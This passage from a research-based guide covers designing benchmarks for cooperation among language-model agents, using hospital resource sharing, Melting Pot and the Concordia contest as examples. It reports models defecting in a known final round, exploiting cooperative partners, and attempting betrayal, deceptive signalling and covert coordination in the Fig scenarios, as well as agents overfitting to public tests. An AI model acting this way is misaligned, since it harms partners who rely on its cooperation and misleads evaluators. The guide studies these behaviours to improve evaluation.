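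Repetition had a much larger effect. Tewolde and colleagues measure welfare on a scale from 0, the result if everyone defects, to 1, the result if everyone cooperates. Average welfare across the models and dilemmas was 0.07 in a single round and 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly. After each round there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so the players could not tell which round would be the last.

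Knowing when a match will end can change the result again. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which Kimi K2 Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Both models knew the length of the match. A designer who looked only at the first nine rounds would have called Kimi highly cooperative. A suite therefore needs at least three kinds of match: a single round, several rounds with a known end, and several with an unknown end.

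Some models respond more strongly to repetition when the prompt draws attention to it. In *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B played 30 rounds against scripted partners and cooperated 53 percentage points more with generous partners than with exploitative ones. The difference rose to 80 points when the prompt included a sentence saying that the best choice in one round may not give the highest total over the whole game, even though the payoffs and rules stayed the same.

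### Hidden information and communication

Players in a game often know different things, and a model can be good in one role and mediocre in another. In Resistance, one of SocialGym's hidden-role games, a few spies know who everyone is and the majority have to work it out. GPT-5-mini was the best of the ten models when it played for the majority but only average as a spy. A single rating for the game would average two different abilities, so a suite should treat each role as its own situation.

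Whether others will later learn of a model's choice also affects how it behaves. Jung and colleagues told the model in half of the trials that future partners would see its choice, and in the other half that the choice would stay anonymous. Three small reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more when the choice was public, compared with only 3.9 points more for two models without reasoning training. A hospital agent might likewise share more readily when the health authority publishes the transfers.

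Conversation gives a model new ways to help a partner and to make mistakes. In Chameleon, another of SocialGym's games, most players know a secret word and must give clues without revealing it to the one who doesn't. The stronger models kept the word out of their clues but often said it in the discussion that followed. A test that allowed only clues would have made them seem better at keeping the secret than they were.

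Xie and colleagues score what models do, the reasons they give and the messages they send. Models built for long reasoning tended to score well on reasons and poorly on messages. In the games with hidden information, GPT-5 Pro averaged 92.0 out of 100 for its reasoning and 66.8 for its communication. One weakness is that Claude Opus 4.5, which graded the reasons, was also one of the 11 models tested. But a second model reproduced the pattern when it regraded some of the games, and the researchers found no significant sign that the grader favoured its own company's models.

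### Enforcement

Hospitals usually back up goodwill with signed agreements and records of who helped whom, and sometimes they let a regional office decide. Tewolde and colleagues added four mechanisms of this kind to their dilemmas.

- **Repetition** lets players reward and punish each other over several rounds.
- **Reputation** gives players a new partner each round and shows them that partner's record.
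- **Mediation** lets players hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public.
- **Contracts** let players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, all of them voted, and they played under the winning proposal. In *CoopEval*'s Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. A good contract for this game needs only one rule, that anyone who defects on a cooperator must give that player 2 points. Exploitation then earns 3 − 2 = 1, and being exploited earns 0 + 2 = 2. Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1 whatever the partner does, so a selfish player will cooperate.

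A mediator can achieve much the same without payments. It could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for the delegating player if only one does. Delegating then never earns less than choosing for oneself, and it earns more when the partner delegates too.

| Mechanism | Average welfare |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Reputation, showing the partner's own record | 0.32 |
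| Reputation, also showing the records of the partner's past partners | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. The prompt told each model to maximise its own points, and defecting does that in these single-round games, so the result is not evidence of bad character. The experiment measures whether a model can find a selfish reason to cooperate when the rules supply one, which is a skill rather than a general tendency.

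Tewolde and colleagues also prove that all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish players if the players are likely enough to meet again or have later partners. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, so the theory allows for the differences in the table but doesn't predict them. Reputation may have done worst because the models misused the records. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with a newcomer with no record.

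The mechanism also changed which models did well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned the second-highest payoff of the six models under mediation and the second-lowest under contracts, where the researchers thought it was sometimes too generous to partners that defected. The uncertainty is large because each combination of models ran only three times. Payoffs count only a model's own earnings, so a low payoff can mean that other models took advantage of it.

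The researchers then simulated a society in which users keep switching to the models that earn more. Welfare rose to at least 0.99 under repetition, mediation and contracts, and fell to 0.02 without a mechanism. Competition between models may spread cooperation or destroy it, depending on the rules. If the health authority fines hospitals that break an agreement, a suite without fines could badly underestimate how much the agents will share.

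### Power, stakes and relationships

The most popular games are symmetric, so neither player has power over the other and the effect of power can't be measured. Experiments with people show that this effect can be large. Ultimatum offers average about 40 per cent of the sum, but in Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis the average gift in the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject it, was about 28 per cent. Part of the apparent fairness in the ultimatum game is therefore probably caution about being rejected.

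A model can also concede too much in a negotiation. In SocialGym's bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81 per cent of the offers that gave it less than half the tokens. Accepting a poor offer is sensible if refusing would bring less, so the figure alone doesn't prove bad judgement. A suite should still put the model in the stronger position in some scenarios and the weaker one in others. An agent acting for a small clinic might concede too much to the large hospital it depends on, while an agent acting for the hospital might exploit the clinics that depend on it.

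Stakes depend partly on the size of the payoffs. Han and colleagues found that multiplying every payoff by the same factor increased cooperation in some models and reduced it in others. But the points in a prompt have no real value, and a decision's seriousness usually comes from the story. A designer can vary the stakes directly by having the same shortage delay a check-up, cancel an operation or put a life at risk.

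Relationships and culture affect what partners expect. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies and reported in 2001 that average offers ranged from 26 to 58 per cent of the stake. The same offer may seem generous in one place and insulting in another. If a model will work in several countries, people from each country should therefore help to write the stories and say what a fair outcome would be, because translating the prompts is not enough.

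### Choosing an option or carrying out the task

In most tests, the model picks one of two labels. An agent with real duties has to notice that there is a decision to make, look up the stock, send a message and place an order. It can fail at any of these steps without choosing to defect.

OpenSocialJax comes closer to such work. At each step, an agent gets a text description of the small area around it, a record of what it has tried, and its own notes. It replies with one action, such as moving or cleaning. A trial lasts up to 400 steps, and five trials take place on the same map. The agents cannot talk to each other and must discover some rules by experiment, such as which pairs of tools remove which kind of waste.

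Guo and colleagues tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in teams of five copies. Every team eventually exhausted the apples in OpenHarvest. Even the strongest model, which discussed the dilemma in its notes, ended up either stripping the orchard or being exploited by others. A model could therefore answer a single question about overuse sensibly and then overuse the resource one apple at a time. But the hidden rules and the ban on talking also made cooperation harder, so these results can't show how much of the failure came from acting step by step. To find out, a designer would have to run the same dilemma both as a single choice and as a step-by-step task.

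### What existing suites cover

| | M3-Bench | SODE | SocialGym | OpenSocialJax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Games** | 24, from one-shot dilemmas to auctions and Werewolf | Prisoner's Dilemma only | 22 in five families | 2 resource dilemmas |
| **Players** | 2 to 9 | Pairs, some drawn from a group of 5 | 2 to 6 | 5 |
| **Length** | One round, or many | 1, 10 or 30 rounds | Mostly many rounds | 5 trials of up to 400 steps |
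| **Hidden information** | In 10 games | Partners' identities in the group test | Hidden states or roles in many games | Rules of the world, and anything out of view |
| **Communication** | With and without, sometimes restricted | None | None, structured or free | None |
| **How the model acts** | Moves and messages | One choice per round | Moves and messages | Step by step in a simulated world |

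M3-Bench has the widest coverage of the four and is the only one with a game built around a penalty for breaking a contract. But its four difficulty levels change several things at once. The models' average behaviour scores lie between 82 and 93 on the first level and between 70 and 86 on the fourth. The fourth level adds hidden information, larger groups and more dependence on language, so nobody can tell from these averages which of these changes lowers the scores.

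SODE covers a single game but varies its circumstances one at a time, which makes its results easier to interpret. It would be the better example for a designer who wants to know why a behaviour changes. But the five models it tests have only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may react differently.

OpenSocialJax shows why a count of scenarios can mislead. OpenCleanup has 57,657,600 possible sets of tool rules, and OpenHarvest has 60,466,176 sets of rules for rewards and regrowth. These are all variants of two dilemmas, and each model was tested on three configurations per dilemma. Having so many configurations makes it very unlikely that a model has memorised the one it is tested on, but they don't broaden the suite's coverage of communication or the number of players.

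Coverage is also of little use if the score doesn't measure the behaviour being tested. SocialGym counts the player with the higher score as the winner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who always defects can never finish behind its partner, so the win rate rewards defection. This scoring suits a test of competitive skill but not a claim about cooperation. None of the four suites is organised by stakes or culture, so the health authority would have to test these itself.

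### Ways to draw the sample

The most direct method is to copy real use. The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued in the 1940s and 1950s that researchers should sample situations as carefully as they sample people, an approach he called representative design. To study how well people judge size, he had a student interrupted at irregular moments in her daily routine and asked to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The health authority could similarly draw decisions at random from last year's transfer records and turn them into scenarios.

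An average over such a sample estimates how the model will behave on the job. The method needs good records, which a new kind of agent won't have, and it tends to miss rare events. If one decision in a thousand concerns a disaster, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10 per cent chance of including one. The features of real situations are also correlated. If hospitals sign contracts only with close neighbours, the sample can't separate the effect of the contract from that of the relationship.

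Spreading the scenarios over all combinations solves the last problem. Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues proposed this for the social sciences in *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature*, calling it "integrative experiment design". They ask researchers to list the dimensions along which experiments on a question could differ, treat every combination as a possible experiment, and sample from that space. A theory then has to predict results across the space, not only in the experiment its author designed.

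An evenly sampled suite includes many combinations that never occur in practice, and its average score depends on how the designer divided up the space. If the suite sampled the 78 ranked games evenly, 27 per cent of the tests would be games where both players want the same outcome, and about 1 per cent would be the Prisoner's Dilemma. The average is therefore not a forecast of everyday behaviour.

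A designer mainly worried about harm can search for failures instead. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) automates this search. A user describes a behaviour, such as betrayal, in ordinary language. Language models break it into more specific behaviours and pick suitable games from a catalogue of 135 or invent new ones. They then change the rules, the opponents or the focal agent's instructions to create an opportunity for the behaviour. A coding agent builds the altered game and a check for whether the behaviour occurred.

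The system produced 204 working scenarios for six behaviours. Five models played each scenario three times. They attempted to cooperate in 79.6 per cent of the cooperation episodes, to betray in 49.7 per cent of the betrayal episodes and to coordinate covertly in 13.3 per cent of the covert coordination episodes. The average over all six behaviours was 45.2 per cent. Building the scenarios cost about $210 per behaviour, not counting the test runs.

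These rates don't measure how often models betray their partners in general, because the system built the scenarios to invite betrayal. The comparison with unaltered games is more informative. In the 60 scenarios where Gu and colleagues had such a control, the alterations raised attempts by an average of 10.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.2 to 18.1. In one public goods game, the other players were programmed to contribute more after the focal agent made two large contributions. Deceptive signalling, in which a player contributes to mislead the others, rose from 2 of 12 episodes to 8.

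Nearly all the altered games combined several changes, so they are more useful for finding a failure than for explaining it. When a model chose the games, 43.7 per cent of the selections became valid tests, compared with 23.4 per cent when the games were drawn at random.

A health authority probably wants all three kinds of sample: one drawn from its records to estimate typical behaviour, one spread over the combinations to find out what changes that behaviour, and one designed to find failures. The results should be reported separately, because combining fifty ordinary scenarios with fifty designed to provoke betrayal would produce an average that describes neither set.

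### A worked example

Suppose the designer wants to spread scenarios over the decisions that two hospitals face and settles on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, Chicken, Battle of the Sexes, Coordination, No Conflict | 6 |
| Story | Plasma, vaccines, ambulances, specialist staff, theatre time | 5 |
| Stakes | Delay, cancelled operation, risk to life | 3 |
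| Rounds | One, ten, unknown end | 3 |
| Information | Both stocks visible, own stock only | 2 |
| Communication | None, one fixed-form message, free talk | 3 |
| Enforcement | None, fine for breaking an agreement | 2 |

Covering every combination would take 6 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 3,240 scenarios. At 20 runs each, that is 64,800 matches per model, not counting any rewording or change of partner.

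Software testers face the same problem when a program has many settings, and they often settle for covering every pair of levels. Here, at least one scenario must combine Chicken with free talk, at least one must combine ambulances with a fine, and so on. There are 240 such pairs, and each scenario contains 21. The suite needs at least 30 scenarios, because each of the six games has to appear with each of the five stories. A careful choice of 30 is enough to cover all 240 pairs, which reduces the number of matches to 600 per model.

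This design can miss effects that need three conditions at once. A model might keep its word when talk is free or when there is no fine, but break it when both are true and the players also know which round is the last. The seven dimensions produce 1,298 combinations of three levels. Each scenario contains 35 of them, so thirty scenarios cover at most 1,050 and leave out at least 248. Covering them all would take at least 90 scenarios.

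Thirty scenarios also make results hard to explain. Chicken with ambulances appears once, perhaps with high stakes, ten rounds and no talk. If the model behaves oddly there, any of those conditions could be the reason. The designer can then keep the game and story fixed and change one other condition at a time. Trying every other level of the five remaining dimensions takes eight more scenarios.

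The dimensions are not fully independent either. A fine large enough to deter defection turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a different game, as the 2-point payment did in *CoopEval*. The label in the first row therefore has to refer to the payoffs before any fine, and the report should say so.

### Checking that the text contains the intended game

The text of a scenario can describe a different game from the one the designer intended. If the plasma story mentions that patients can transfer to the other hospital, holding back does little harm, and the Prisoner's Dilemma loses most of its conflict. A passing reference to next month's shortage turns a single round into a repeated game. Language models add such details freely when they write stories.

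A program can check that the recorded payoffs have the right order, as Cobben and colleagues did, but it can't check that the prose matches them. For that, the designer needs readers who haven't seen the payoffs. Having them rank the four outcomes for each hospital, using only the text, is simpler than asking them to name the game, which works only with people who know game theory. Someone guessing would get one hospital's ranking right once in 24 tries on average, so correct rankings from several readers are strong evidence that the text conveys the intended payoffs. The readers should also say how many rounds they expect, who knows what, and whether anyone outside the two hospitals is affected.

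Human reviewers judged 54 of 60 scenarios generated by Gu and colleagues to be good tests of the intended behaviour, but they often said they couldn't clearly tell that behaviour from normal play. Two reviewers labelled the same episodes for whether the model had attempted the behaviour, and they agreed in 17 of 20 cases for catalogue games and 23 of 29 for new ones.

The model also has to understand the scenario. In one generated game, Lantern Berths, players choose berths and see how many others chose the same one. A model repeatedly mistook those counts for payoffs. It concluded that an ally had betrayed it, when a different player had entered the berth, and it based its later attempts to recruit partners on that mistake. Asking the model about the payoffs before play should catch many such errors.

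The scoring rule needs as much scrutiny as the story. Gu and colleagues' rule for successful cooperation required a mutually beneficial outcome, which the model applying the rule sometimes equated with winning the game. In Avalon, a hidden-role game, the model recorded 15 cases of completed cooperation but only 2 successes, mostly because an opponent assassinated one of the cooperating players afterwards.

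The designer needs to rewrite scenarios that fail these checks rather than delete them, because deleting them changes the sample. Scenarios where hospitals can talk freely but can't see each other's stocks are harder to write than ones with no talking and visible stocks, so they will probably fail more often. If the designer drops them, the finished suite will have the fewest tests of the situations in which hospitals can most easily mislead each other.

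## Choosing the partners and holding scenarios back

The thirty scenarios in the worked example don't specify who runs the other hospital. This partner could be a copy of the focal agent, another company's model, a short program or a human manager, and the same agent can look cooperative with one of them and ruthless or gullible with another. The designer also has to decide which scenarios and partners to show developers in advance, since developers can tune their agents to the ones they know.

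### How copies hide differences

In self-play, a model plays against copies of itself. In cross-play, it plays against different models. The results can differ widely even for very simple strategies. This table shows the points that three of them earn in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| Strategy | Against its own copy | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector |
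|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 10 | 50 | 10 |

Self-play can't distinguish an agent that always cooperates from one that plays tit-for-tat, because both cooperate in every round and earn 30 points. Against a constant defector, the first agent keeps cooperating and its partner earns 50 points, while tit-for-tat loses only the opening round. A constant defector does badly against its own copy but earns the highest total in the table against a constant cooperator.

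Self-play can also make coordination look too easy, because copies of the same agent share habits. In SILICA's naming game, for example, the agents all picked the first name on the list. If two hospitals use systems from different companies, those systems may not have shared habits to help them coordinate.

### Programs, copies, other models and people

| Partner | Cost | Control | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
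| Scripted program | Cheap to run, but someone has to write and test each script | Complete, since it follows the same rule with every agent | Low, especially if the players can talk |
| Copy of the focal agent | One more model call per move and no design work | Low, since the partner changes with the agent | High only if one system will run both sides |
| Other models | One more call per move, with many pairs to run | Moderate, as long as the versions stay available | High if several companies supply the systems |
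| People | Highest, because of recruitment, payment and scheduling | Lowest | Highest, if they resemble the real partners and have something at stake |

Scripted partners are best for finding out why an agent behaves a certain way. A partner that defects once and then cooperates tests forgiveness, and one that never retaliates tests whether the agent takes advantage. Cross-play, in which the tested models play each other, better predicts behaviour in a market with several suppliers, but the number of runs grows quickly because ten models form 45 different pairs and twenty form 190. The ranking also depends on which models take part, because a few easily exploited models will raise the scores of the agents that exploit them. The benchmark's report should therefore name the exact version of every partner and give the results against each one.

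The choice of partners depends largely on how the system will be used. Self-play is the realistic test if the health authority plans to install one system in every hospital, and cross-play is the realistic test if each hospital will buy its own. In either case, a few scripted partners should show how the agent treats those who hoard and those who give in easily, and a small trial with hospital managers can check whether the results hold with people.

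### Partners that stay and partners that change

Whether the partner stays the same also matters, since a fixed partner can reciprocate cooperation later. In CoopEval, welfare was lower with changing partners even when players could see a partner's record.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* compared five small open models with people in matches of 100 rounds. The human results come from a 2022 experiment by Eladio Montero-Porras and colleagues, in which 92 people kept the same partner and 96 changed partners. The table gives cooperation rates for the people and three of the models:

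| Player | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini | 28% | 50% |

Cooperation by Falcon, the fourth model, stayed above 87 per cent in both conditions, and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with changing partners. People's cooperation fell by about half, while no model's fell by more than 5 percentage points.

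The models didn't follow the human pattern, but the study can't show why because the researchers changed several things at once. In the changing condition, they told the model that its opponent would change, removed the history of earlier moves with that opponent, and paired the model with an agent that had no memory. They also didn't repeat the runs or test for statistical significance, so Phi's rise of 22 points might not recur.

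Qwen's perfect record is particularly hard to interpret. It earned 300 points in each condition, or 3 points in each of 100 rounds, so its partner must also have cooperated every time, and Qwen never had to respond to a defection. Blue was the cooperative option throughout and came first in the prompt, so a model that always picked the first option would have produced the same record. A better test would keep the history in both conditions, change only the facts about the partner, swap the options in half the runs, and include scripted partners that defect.

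### Melting Pot: strangers in a familiar world

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, faced the problem of familiar partners before language models became common. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presented a suite of 21 simulated worlds and about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 worlds and 250 scenarios.

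Melting Pot separates the "substrate" (the physical world and its rules) from the "background population" (the partners in it). Agents can practise in the substrate without limit, but they never meet the background population before the test. The score is the focal players' average return and excludes their partners' returns. A fall in the score from practice to test can therefore come from the new partners but not from an unfamiliar map.

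Leibo and colleagues give the example of a maker of self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival systems or most of the traffic, so it needs cars that behave well in both situations. Melting Pot calls the first a visitor scenario and the second a resident scenario.

In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players plant and eat berries of three colours. A player gets 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other. Each colour ripens faster the more of the field it covers. In one visitor scenario, four focal players who prefer red join twelve strangers who plant green.

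The visitors prefer red berries, but they should notice that their hosts are planting green and do the same. In the 2022 version, the field has 348 patches, and the chance that an unripe berry ripens in one step is 0.000005 times the number of patches with its colour. If every patch is green and unripe, about 0.61 berries ripen per step, worth 0.61 points to a player who prefers red. If the visitors keep a quarter of the field red, only 0.34 green and 0.04 red berries ripen per step, worth about 0.42 points to the same player.

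In the 2021 tests, two versions of a standard learning program called A3C scored almost equally well at this game with the partners they had trained with. The selfish version, rewarded for its own points, averaged 63.8, and the prosocial version, rewarded for the group's average, scored 60.4. When they visited the green planters, the selfish version earned 137.5 and the prosocial one 14.0.

Clean Up has the same dilemma as OpenCleanup, where apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. In one resident scenario, five focal players meet two strangers who clean only while at least two others are cleaning. Two focal players must therefore clean first. Once both strangers have joined, one focal player can leave, because each stranger still sees two others cleaning. If the second focal player also leaves, each stranger sees only one other cleaning, and both stop.

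A harder version puts four focal players with three strangers who eat apples and never clean. The prosocial version of V-MPO, another learning program, averaged 188.6 points with its training partners but only 28.4 here. Three free-riders would lower any team's return, so the drop doesn't prove overfitting. Leibo and colleagues usually judged such results against an agent trained on the test scenario itself, but here that agent was selfish and scored zero.

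Melting Pot also has a test in which every player is a copy of one trained agent, which exposes teams that rely on specialists. In a game about chemical reactions, a team trained with the OPRE program earned 237.9 points per player, but groups of identical copies earned 1.5 because each specialist had learned to depend on teammates for the other jobs.

### A high score can come from exploitation

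The Prisoner's Dilemma results show that an agent can earn a high Melting Pot score by exploiting cooperative partners. Prosocial A3C earned 20.0 points with its training partners, while selfish A3C earned only 7.1 with its own. But when each visited seven strangers who nearly always cooperate, the selfish version earned 30.9 and the prosocial version 5.7. Leibo and colleagues say a rational visitor's objective is to exploit these strangers. The score can support a claim that an agent can look after its own interests, but a health authority could not use it to find an agent that treats others well.

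Leibo and colleagues say that prosocial agents did poorly in some coordination games because the agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. This can't be the whole explanation, because prosocial A3C did badly with partners who hardly ever defect. In the Battle of the Sexes, it also earned only 1.9 points with strangers who always choose Bach, while the selfish version earned 8.3, although it only had to follow their choice. An agent given the group's average reward may instead learn to let others do the work, a known problem that Leibo and colleagues mention elsewhere.

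The suite can also measure how the partners fare. On average, the background players earned more with the prosocial agents than with the selfish ones. A designer who claims that an agent is cooperative should report the partners' return next to the agent's own.

Rescaling can mislead too. To compare different worlds, Melting Pot converts returns to a scale on which the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. In a game called Coins, an agent that moved at random did so badly that all the trained agents seemed strong. Agapiou and colleagues looked at how the trained agents played and found that none had learned to cooperate. In several kitchen games, the random agent scored highest because it stayed out of the way of competent partners.

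It is difficult to build unfamiliar partners that behave in a particular way when no existing agent does. For one world, Leibo and colleagues needed partners that would guard one entrance to an orchard and leave half the apples alone. To get them, they trained programs with a penalty for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. The programs behaved like trustworthy partners without a general understanding of trust, which is enough for testing whether another agent can cooperate with them.

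The scenarios are public, so the separation between training and testing depends on researchers not training on them. A later competition on AIcrowd enforced this separation by naming four worlds for practice and choosing the winners on scenarios the developers had not seen. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that a score above 1 in that competition meant an entry had beaten the best earlier baseline.

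### The Concordia Contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a late-2024 contest that applied the same approach to language models. In total, 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted a final agent. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page, the main goal was to build a community of researchers, and learning which designs cooperate well was a secondary goal.

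Every team had to use Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, and wrote only the surrounding code, so the contest compared this code and not the underlying models. The code might store memories, do calculations or make the model consider certain questions before it acted. Agents stated their intended actions in ordinary language, and a "game master" program determined the results. Each agent also received a personality and life history that its designers had not seen.

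The scenarios came from five text environments:

| Environment | Situation |
|---|---|
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourites try to end up in the same pub, which may turn out to be closed |
| Haggling | Merchants bargain over the price of fruit |
| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to win support at home |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose between striking for higher pay and earning a day's wages |
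| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt |

In the development phase, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The final evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios that varied the time, place, number of players and partners. Some scenarios had a focal majority and others a focal minority, as in Melting Pot. An agent's score was its own return, scaled from 0 (the lowest possible result in the scenario) to 1 (the highest). The organisers tried to avoid rewarding exploitation by designing most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding arrangements that also helped its partners.

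The mean score was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. Scores varied greatly between scenarios, and in one the average was nearly 0.9. Only five agents did clearly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent".

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each environment with the abilities it seemed to require. Scores were between 10 and 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues then estimated an ability profile for each agent, the set of strengths and weaknesses that would best explain its scores. The top agents differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, or enforcing norms.

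These profiles are useful for suggesting what to test next, but five environments are too few to separate the abilities. Only Pub Coordination was labelled for coordination, and only Reality Show was labelled for following conventions. A low score in Reality Show could therefore come from trouble with conventions or from anything else about that environment. The analysis behind the profiles also kept only the labels that went with lower scores, so it could not have found any that made a scenario easier. For some agents, the profile predicted new scores less accurately than the agent's own average did.

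The organisers also had a language model describe how the agents behaved. One merchant selling bruised apples said she had paid two coins for each, offered them at one and a half, and then suggested one and a quarter. The model praised her adaptability and called the result a "pragmatic agreement". If she was telling the truth about her costs, she was selling at a loss. Such summaries can help a designer find interesting matches, but they can't replace a check of who gained what.

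The five best entries and the baseline then played one another. The organisers ranked them with Elo ratings, a system from chess that adjusts players' ratings after each result. The entry that had led the evaluation with 1588 points came last with 1433, below the baseline. The entry that had placed fourth in the evaluation won. Three other ranking methods put the former leader fourth but produced the same winner. Anyone who needed an agent to work with the finalists would have chosen badly by relying on results with the first set of partners.

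Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and it sometimes failed to produce a relevant answer. The mean of 0.426 is therefore poor evidence of how well current models would cooperate in the same scenarios, and the test's structure is now more useful than its scores.

### Why did scores fall in the evaluation?

Several participants reported that their agents scored much higher in development than in the evaluation. Overfitting would produce this pattern. The participants made 878 submission attempts in total, and a team that keeps every change that raises its score will probably keep some that help only with the public scenarios.

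But the reports alone don't prove this. Teams whose agents held up had less reason to say so. The evaluation was also harder in at least one respect, because all the development partners were inclined to cooperate and some of the evaluation partners were not. An agent can lose points to hostile partners without having been tuned to friendly ones. Lucky selection may also contribute, as with the company that released the best of its twenty versions.

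A designer can separate these explanations by running an untuned baseline in both phases and by changing the scenarios and the partners separately. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Test | Agent | Baseline | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development scenarios and partners | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Development scenarios, new partners | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| New scenarios, development partners | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
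| New scenarios and partners | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

The agent's score fell by 0.19 from the first row to the last. The baseline fell by 0.10 although nobody had tuned it, so about half of the agent's fall probably came from harder tests. The agent's lead over the baseline shrank by the other 0.09, which points to overfitting or lucky selection. New scenarios alone reduced the lead by 0.07 and new partners alone reduced it by 0.03, so the team seems to have tuned the agent mainly to the scenarios. The designer can run the chosen agent again on the development scenarios to find out how much of the lost lead was due to luck.

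### What to keep secret, and for how long

Developers need to know what the test is about, or they can't build an agent for the purpose. The Concordia organisers told the teams how the scoring worked and that cooperation would usually pay, but they didn't reveal the final scenarios or partners. The health authority could divide its information in the same way:

| Publish before the test | Keep secret until retirement |
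|---|---|
| The claim, the population of situations and the scoring rule | The text and payoffs of the held-out scenarios |
| The dimensions and the method of drawing scenarios from them | The combinations actually drawn |
| Development scenarios with sample partners | The scripts, prompts and model versions of the held-out partners |
| The number of held-out scenarios | Records of the matches, which would reveal the scenarios |

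A commercial model usually runs on its developer's computers, so the developer receives every prompt in the test. The authority therefore needs an agreement that the developer won't store the prompts or train on them. Without one, it should treat a scenario as seen after a single use. It should also treat held-out scenarios as seen if a developer receives detailed scores on them and uses those scores to choose which version to release.

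It makes sense to replace scenarios according to how they have been used, because no fixed number of months suits every suite. At a minimum, the designer should add new scenarios for each new generation of models and retire any batch that has leaked or guided development. For example, the first round of testing could use batches A and B, after which the designer publishes A. The second round uses B and C, and the designer then publishes B. From B onwards, each batch is used in two rounds, so consecutive rounds share a batch and can be compared.

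The overlap can also reveal leaks. If a new model does much better on B than on C, it may have been exposed to B after the batch's earlier use, or C may be harder. The designer can check by running both batches on an older model that hasn't changed since before the first round. If the older model scores the same on both, exposure to B is the more likely explanation.

The report should show development and held-out scores side by side, with equal prominence. It should also give the number of scenarios behind each score, the uncertainty, the baseline's results and how many times the developer saw a development score. Averaging the two scores would hide the gap between them and reward developers for tuning to the development scenarios.

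### Can outsiders check a secret test?

Nobody outside the project can check a secret test. An organiser could drop scenarios that make a favoured company look bad, and even an honest organiser can miss errors that readers of a public test would soon find. Anyone can inspect a public suite such as Melting Pot, but they can also train on it.

Organisers can answer most of this objection by making the secrecy temporary. The Concordia scenarios, evaluation code and submitted agents are now public, and outsiders can rerun the contest because Gemma 2 is available to download. Companies often withdraw commercial models, and may do so before the scenarios become public, so organisers who test these models should also publish the full match records when they retire a batch of scenarios.

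Organisers who publish their scenarios only after the matches can prove that these are the ones they used by publishing a cryptographic hash before the first match. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. Once the scenarios are public, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the codes. The hash should also cover the partners' scripts and the scoring program, since changing either could alter the results.

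The organisers also need a few reviewers with no stake in the tested companies, because a hash can't show that the scenarios were any good and doesn't help a buyer who needs an answer before the batch is retired. The reviewers would read the held-out scenarios under a confidentiality agreement, check that the text contains the intended game, and rerun a random sample of matches. Other outsiders still have to trust them until the batch is retired, so a health authority about to sign a contract should ask who the reviewers were and what they found.

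## Deciding how many scenarios to run and how to combine the scores

Suppose a test report gives model A a score of 0.72 and model B 0.63. The health authority wants to know whether A would also score higher in the situations its hospitals will face, but the suite contains only a sample of those. The answer depends on why the scores differ.

### Five sources of difference

If several models play several games, each with several stories and several runs, their scores can differ for five reasons:

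- **Model:** some models cooperate more than others across all the games.
- **Game:** some games produce more cooperation from every model.
- **Model-by-game interaction:** models rank differently in different games.
- **Story within game:** a story raises or lowers the scores in its game, often by more for one model than for another.
- **Run-to-run noise:** a model answers the same prompt differently on different runs.

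Statisticians express each source of variation as a variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because the variances of independent sources add up. The method of separating them is called generalizability theory. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed it for educational and psychological tests, where the pupils correspond to the models and the examiners or questions to the games.

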